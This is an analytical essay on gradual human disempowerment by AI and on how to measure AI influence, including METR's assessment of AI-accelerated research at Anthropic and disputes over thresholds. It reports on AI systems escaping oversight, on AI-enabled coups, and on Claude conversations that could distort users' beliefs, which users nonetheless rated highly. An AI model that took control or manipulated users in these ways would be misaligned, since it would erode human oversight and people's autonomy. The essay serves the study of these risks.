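Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers, police and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. The comparison has limits, because Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy. However, Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil.

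These losses could reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which makes further replacement easier. Even a good remedy for one loss may cause another. If workers lose their wages, a government can tax AI companies and send everyone a monthly payment. But people would then depend on the government for their income, and the government would no longer need the revenue from taxing their wages.

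The weakest step in the argument is the claim that institutions will serve people less if they need them less. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work, largely because pensioners vote. Voting can therefore protect people who produce little. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and that human officials still count the votes and enforce the results. No country has tested whether elections can protect people when hardly anyone's work is needed.

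### Sudden and accumulating risks

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is an abrupt catastrophe, such as a highly capable AI system seizing control. An accumulative risk builds up from many smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption, which weaken a society until a shock it could once have survived causes irreversible collapse.

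Accumulative risk, as Kasirzadeh describes it, ends in a breakdown, but gradual disempowerment might never cause one. Courts could work faster, crime could fall and the economy could grow while people lost the ability to change any of it. An analyst worried about accumulating harms would check how well a society recovers from shocks, but to detect disempowerment they would have to find out who makes the decisions and whether anyone can still overrule them.

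### Whether people would notice and resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes both accounts for treating technology as the force that drives history and society as offering little resistance. He objects that their feedback loops only make things worse, whereas people can respond by forming movements, passing laws and changing their minds. People also act on what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, for example, they withdraw their money and it fails. Jedlička therefore thinks the anticipation of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives, and that gradual trends could branch or reverse.

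He is right that neither account explains when resistance would succeed. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and they claim that each institution people might use to resist is becoming less dependent on them. Conflict also doesn't necessarily restore anyone's influence, since a frightened government might respond to unrest by automating its police. Strikes worked in the past because owners needed the workers. If AI removes that need, people will have the most leverage early on, when the harm is still small and hard to prove.

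People may also notice a problem and neglect it. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how this could happen in a government that relies on highly capable AI. Visible emergencies take money and staff from slow problems. The experts who could study those problems leave or move to emergency work, so the government becomes less able to question its AI systems and delegates more to them. The values built into those systems then stay fixed while people's values change.

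Whether such a loss is reversible depends on how an institution replaces its experts. Suppose an office has 100 analysts and loses 10% of them to emergency work each year. If it can always recruit four a year from outside, it shrinks until it levels off at about 40. If only its own analysts can train new ones, and it takes 20 of them to train one newcomer a year, the office shrinks by 5% a year. After 45 years about ten analysts remain, and together they can train one newcomer every two years.

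Sahoo's simulations assume a strong version of this trap. In them, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years if people can formally contest decisions and some funding goes to problems according to their impact. No such government exists, so these figures come from the model's assumptions rather than data and are not forecasts. Sahoo's remedies include constitutionally protected budgets for prevention, which would deliberately make the government less efficient.

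Some people do appear to have noticed the change. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of creating their successors, and urged AI companies to slow down. If the head of a leading company says this in public, ignorance is probably not the main obstacle. Kulveit and colleagues attribute the failure to act mostly to competition, in which those who hold back lose ground to those who don't. Creeping normality would explain a separate problem, which is that staff in an office may not notice how much they have handed over if they give up one routine task after another and compare each step only with the last.

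### Power in a few hands

AI could also shift power from most people to a few. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and two colleagues, argues that a small group could use AI systems that obey only them to seize control of a country, because they would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same mechanism, but a coup would leave particular humans in charge and could happen quickly.

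In the near future, power concentrating among the owners of AI seems at least as plausible as everyone losing power, since a company or government owns each large AI system and gives it instructions. Kulveit and colleagues reply that owners might not stay in control, because AI may work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee. They also cite the English landed aristocracy, who held most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

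If AI carried out every business decision in a country on the orders of five owners, AI's share of decisions would be 100%, but the five owners would still hold all the power. Any count of what AI does should therefore be paired with a count of the people who can tell it what to do.

### Measuring influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose several indicators but do not specify the level at which any of them becomes dangerous. The table includes five of these indicators and adds governments' reliance on taxes from wages, which follows from their argument.

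| Indicator | Can anyone measure it now? | Baseline | Possible false alarm | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP | Roughly | Close to zero before 2023 | A boom in building data centers | AI companies and their customers |
| Major decisions made mainly by AI | No | None yet | Managers who often accept good advice | Companies and public offices |
| Unsupervised AI spending | In principle | Older automatic trading and ordering | Programs trading back and forth | Banks, card networks and AI companies |
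| AI-made culture | Partly | Works from before late 2022 | Uploads that nobody watches | Online platforms |
| Complexity of legislation | Yes | Decades of published laws | Laws that grow for other reasons | The public |
| Reliance on wage taxes | Yes | Decades of budgets | A tax cut or a stock-market boom | The public |

**AI's share of GDP.** National accounts divide income mainly between workers and owners. Kulveit and colleagues want AI as a separate category, but it is hard to decide what to count in it. If a law firm replaces $1 million of salaries with a $200,000 AI service, statisticians could credit AI with the $200,000 the AI company earns or the $1 million the work used to cost. By the first method, AI's share is still tiny. In mid-2026, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was less than 0.1% of world output. The second method would give a larger figure, but it requires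 knowing what people would have charged for work they no longer do.

Measuring how many major decisions AI makes would first require defining when a decision that a person signs counts as made mainly by AI. The rate at which people overrule the AI can mislead because it doesn't show what share of the AI's errors they catch. For example, if 20 of every 1,000 recommendations are bad in one office and 80 are bad in another, and the staff in each catch 16, both offices overrule the AI 1.6% of the time. But the first office catches 80% of the errors and the second catches 20%. An auditor could tell them apart by planting errors and counting how many the staff find. Companies would have to agree to this, and most have no reason to volunteer.

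**Unsupervised spending** by AI systems may be the easiest of the new indicators to build, because payments leave records. Banks could label each payment that an AI system makes without a person approving it. The total could overstate real spending, because two trading programs that pass the same $100 between them 50 times would add $5,000 to it. It would also include purchases that pose little threat, such as an AI system reordering printer paper within a fixed budget. It would be more useful to track how much AI systems may spend before a person has to approve, and whether companies keep raising that limit.

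**AI-made culture.** Kulveit and colleagues would measure widely consumed works, which is sensible because AI can fill a website with songs that nobody plays. Detecting AI's work is harder. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written articles and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. If AI writes 5% of articles, the detector flags 6.4% of all articles. If AI's share then doubles to 10%, but its writing has become so natural that the detector catches only half of it, the detector flags 6.8%, barely more than before. Platforms could get better figures by requiring creators to disclose their use of AI and checking a random sample.

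The complexity of legislation is a poor measure of human control, even though words and cross-references are easy to count. Legislators wrote long and baffling laws well before AI, and an AI system could draft a short, clear law that no legislator had thought about. A better test would be to ask legislators questions about a bill they had just passed, without AI to help them, and to repeat the test every few years.

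**Wage taxes.** In the 2024 fiscal year, individual income taxes supplied about 49% of US federal revenue, payroll taxes 35% and corporate income taxes 11%. Individual income tax also falls on investment income, but even if only half of it came from wages, taxes on wages would supply about 60% of federal revenue. This indicator has a long public record and is directly relevant to the argument about the state.

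It also points to a force against disempowerment, the kind of force Jedlička finds missing. If $1 trillion of income moved from wages taxed at 25% to profits taxed at 15%, the government would lose $100 billion a year. That loss would give it a strong reason to protect wages, which would preserve its dependence on workers, or to tax AI profits more heavily, which would weaken that dependence.

All six indicators concern institutions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), whose researchers include two of Kulveit's coauthors, studied individuals. It used an automated, privacy-preserving method to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. For example, Claude might write a complete personal message on a sensitive matter, which the user then seems to send. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations,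 but more often in those about personal subjects such as relationships. They became more common over time, and users rated these conversations higher than others.

The ratings suggest that users would not report the problem themselves. However, the study measured the potential for harm and had little data on what people did afterward. The rise over time might also reflect a change in who uses Claude and what they use it for. And a person can take bad advice from a chatbot without society losing control, so this is at most indirect evidence for gradual disempowerment.

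### Who does AI research

AI companies can measure the replacement of people most closely in their own laboratories, where AI now helps build its successors. *Gemini 4 Argon*, a Google DeepMind safety report from October 2026, found no significant overall acceleration of AI research. Parts of the work were becoming automated, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

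That figure is reassuring but hard to interpret, because it counts every change equally and records whether people were involved, not whether they were in control. Suppose people help with 88 of 100 changes, and AI systems then make 26 extra minor repairs on their own. The human share falls to 70%, although people do as much as before. The share could also stay at 88% while people went from designing changes to glancing at them. Google could make the figure more informative by weighting changes by importance and publishing it regularly.

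Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on November 29 that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to create better AI, was a major factor in the laboratory's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with October's finding. The situation may have changed in the weeks between, or AI may have become a large part of the work without yet making the whole process faster.

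Other evidence suggests that people still matter a great deal. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, Owen describes a test in which models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. One model achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and another achieved 2%.

### How fast Anthropic is moving

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

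The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests. The table gives estimates of how fast Anthropic's models have improved since October 2025, relative to the earlier period.

| Basis of the estimate | Relative speed |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 |
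| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a stretch before late 2025, so using that period as the baseline could make later progress look faster than it is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. A lasting acceleration looks more likely when the unreleased models are included, but only people with access to company data could have included them.

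METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models does not explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

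Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This sounds inconsistent with a doubling overall, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how both could be true. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In simplified form,

growth in capability = growth in computing power + growth from better methods

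Suppose each normally contributes half. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to arrive three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally,

rate of discovery = √(labor × computing power for experiments)

and tripling the rate with the same computing power takes nine times as much labor. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because good ideas get harder to find. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If labor counted for a third instead of a half, tripling the rate would take 27 times as much. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

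Research can speed up while people still control it. Brinsa reports that METR mostly found AI helping people do research, with early signs of more independent work in some parts of training. The more immediate loss may be that everyone else has less time to examine each model when a company builds them faster.

### A threshold at twice the speed

According to Cotra, Anthropic meets its threshold for AI-accelerated research when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and when AI is plausibly the cause.

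The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, described this as more likely too high than too low, and added that the company might plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two." METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

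Anthropic's February report had drawn similar criticism. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the staff survey was small and its questions were too coarse.

In early November, Anthropic stated in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it amended the filing to declare the threshold met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Cotra had argued four days earlier that the company had already crossed the threshold.

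Part of this disagreement is about the baseline. METR compared recent progress with a 19-month average, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year on average and by 12 in its best sustained period. A rise of 20 points in a year would then be 2.0 times the average but only 1.7 times the best. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had also changed the threshold not long before. The new version may be better, but outsiders will find the result harder to trust when a company revises its own threshold shortly before reaching it.

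The word "expects" is useful because the data cannot separate 1.9 from 2.1, and a company that waited for proof could be well past the threshold before it acted. But outsiders can't check a private expectation, so the company largely decides when the threshold is met. A policy could avoid this by adding a second trigger based on a published measure, such as an estimate above 1.5 from an outside evaluator. The company would then have to respond to whichever trigger came first.

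A measure of this kind may also become less useful over time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure as they improve.

### Independent access to company data

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, since publishing a faster way to do AI research could speed up the process that worries people. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position. METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

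METR's terms for assessing research speed were still better than those of some earlier reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. For the research speed assessment, METR saw internal training data and test scores for unreleased models, and it could tell readers when a redaction affected its findings. Anthropic could still decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on the company's records of them.

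Companies can also publish more data themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how much the company's researchers use AI agents, how they spend their time, how many experiments they run and how the company's models score on a capability index. Several measures are harder to misread than one, but OpenAI chooses which to include and can stop publishing them at any time.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has long handled a similar problem by collecting confidential payroll data from employers and publishing only totals. A public body could do the same for AI research, with legal power to demand the records and a fixed definition of each measure. Because there are only a handful of leading companies, though, a total could reveal what each of them was doing. The body could instead publish figures relative to October 2025, set at 100, and give the full data to a few cleared reviewers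 from rival evaluation groups. Delaying publication by a year would protect the companies' secrets better, but at the pace METR estimates, AI now progresses about as much in one year as it previously did in two.
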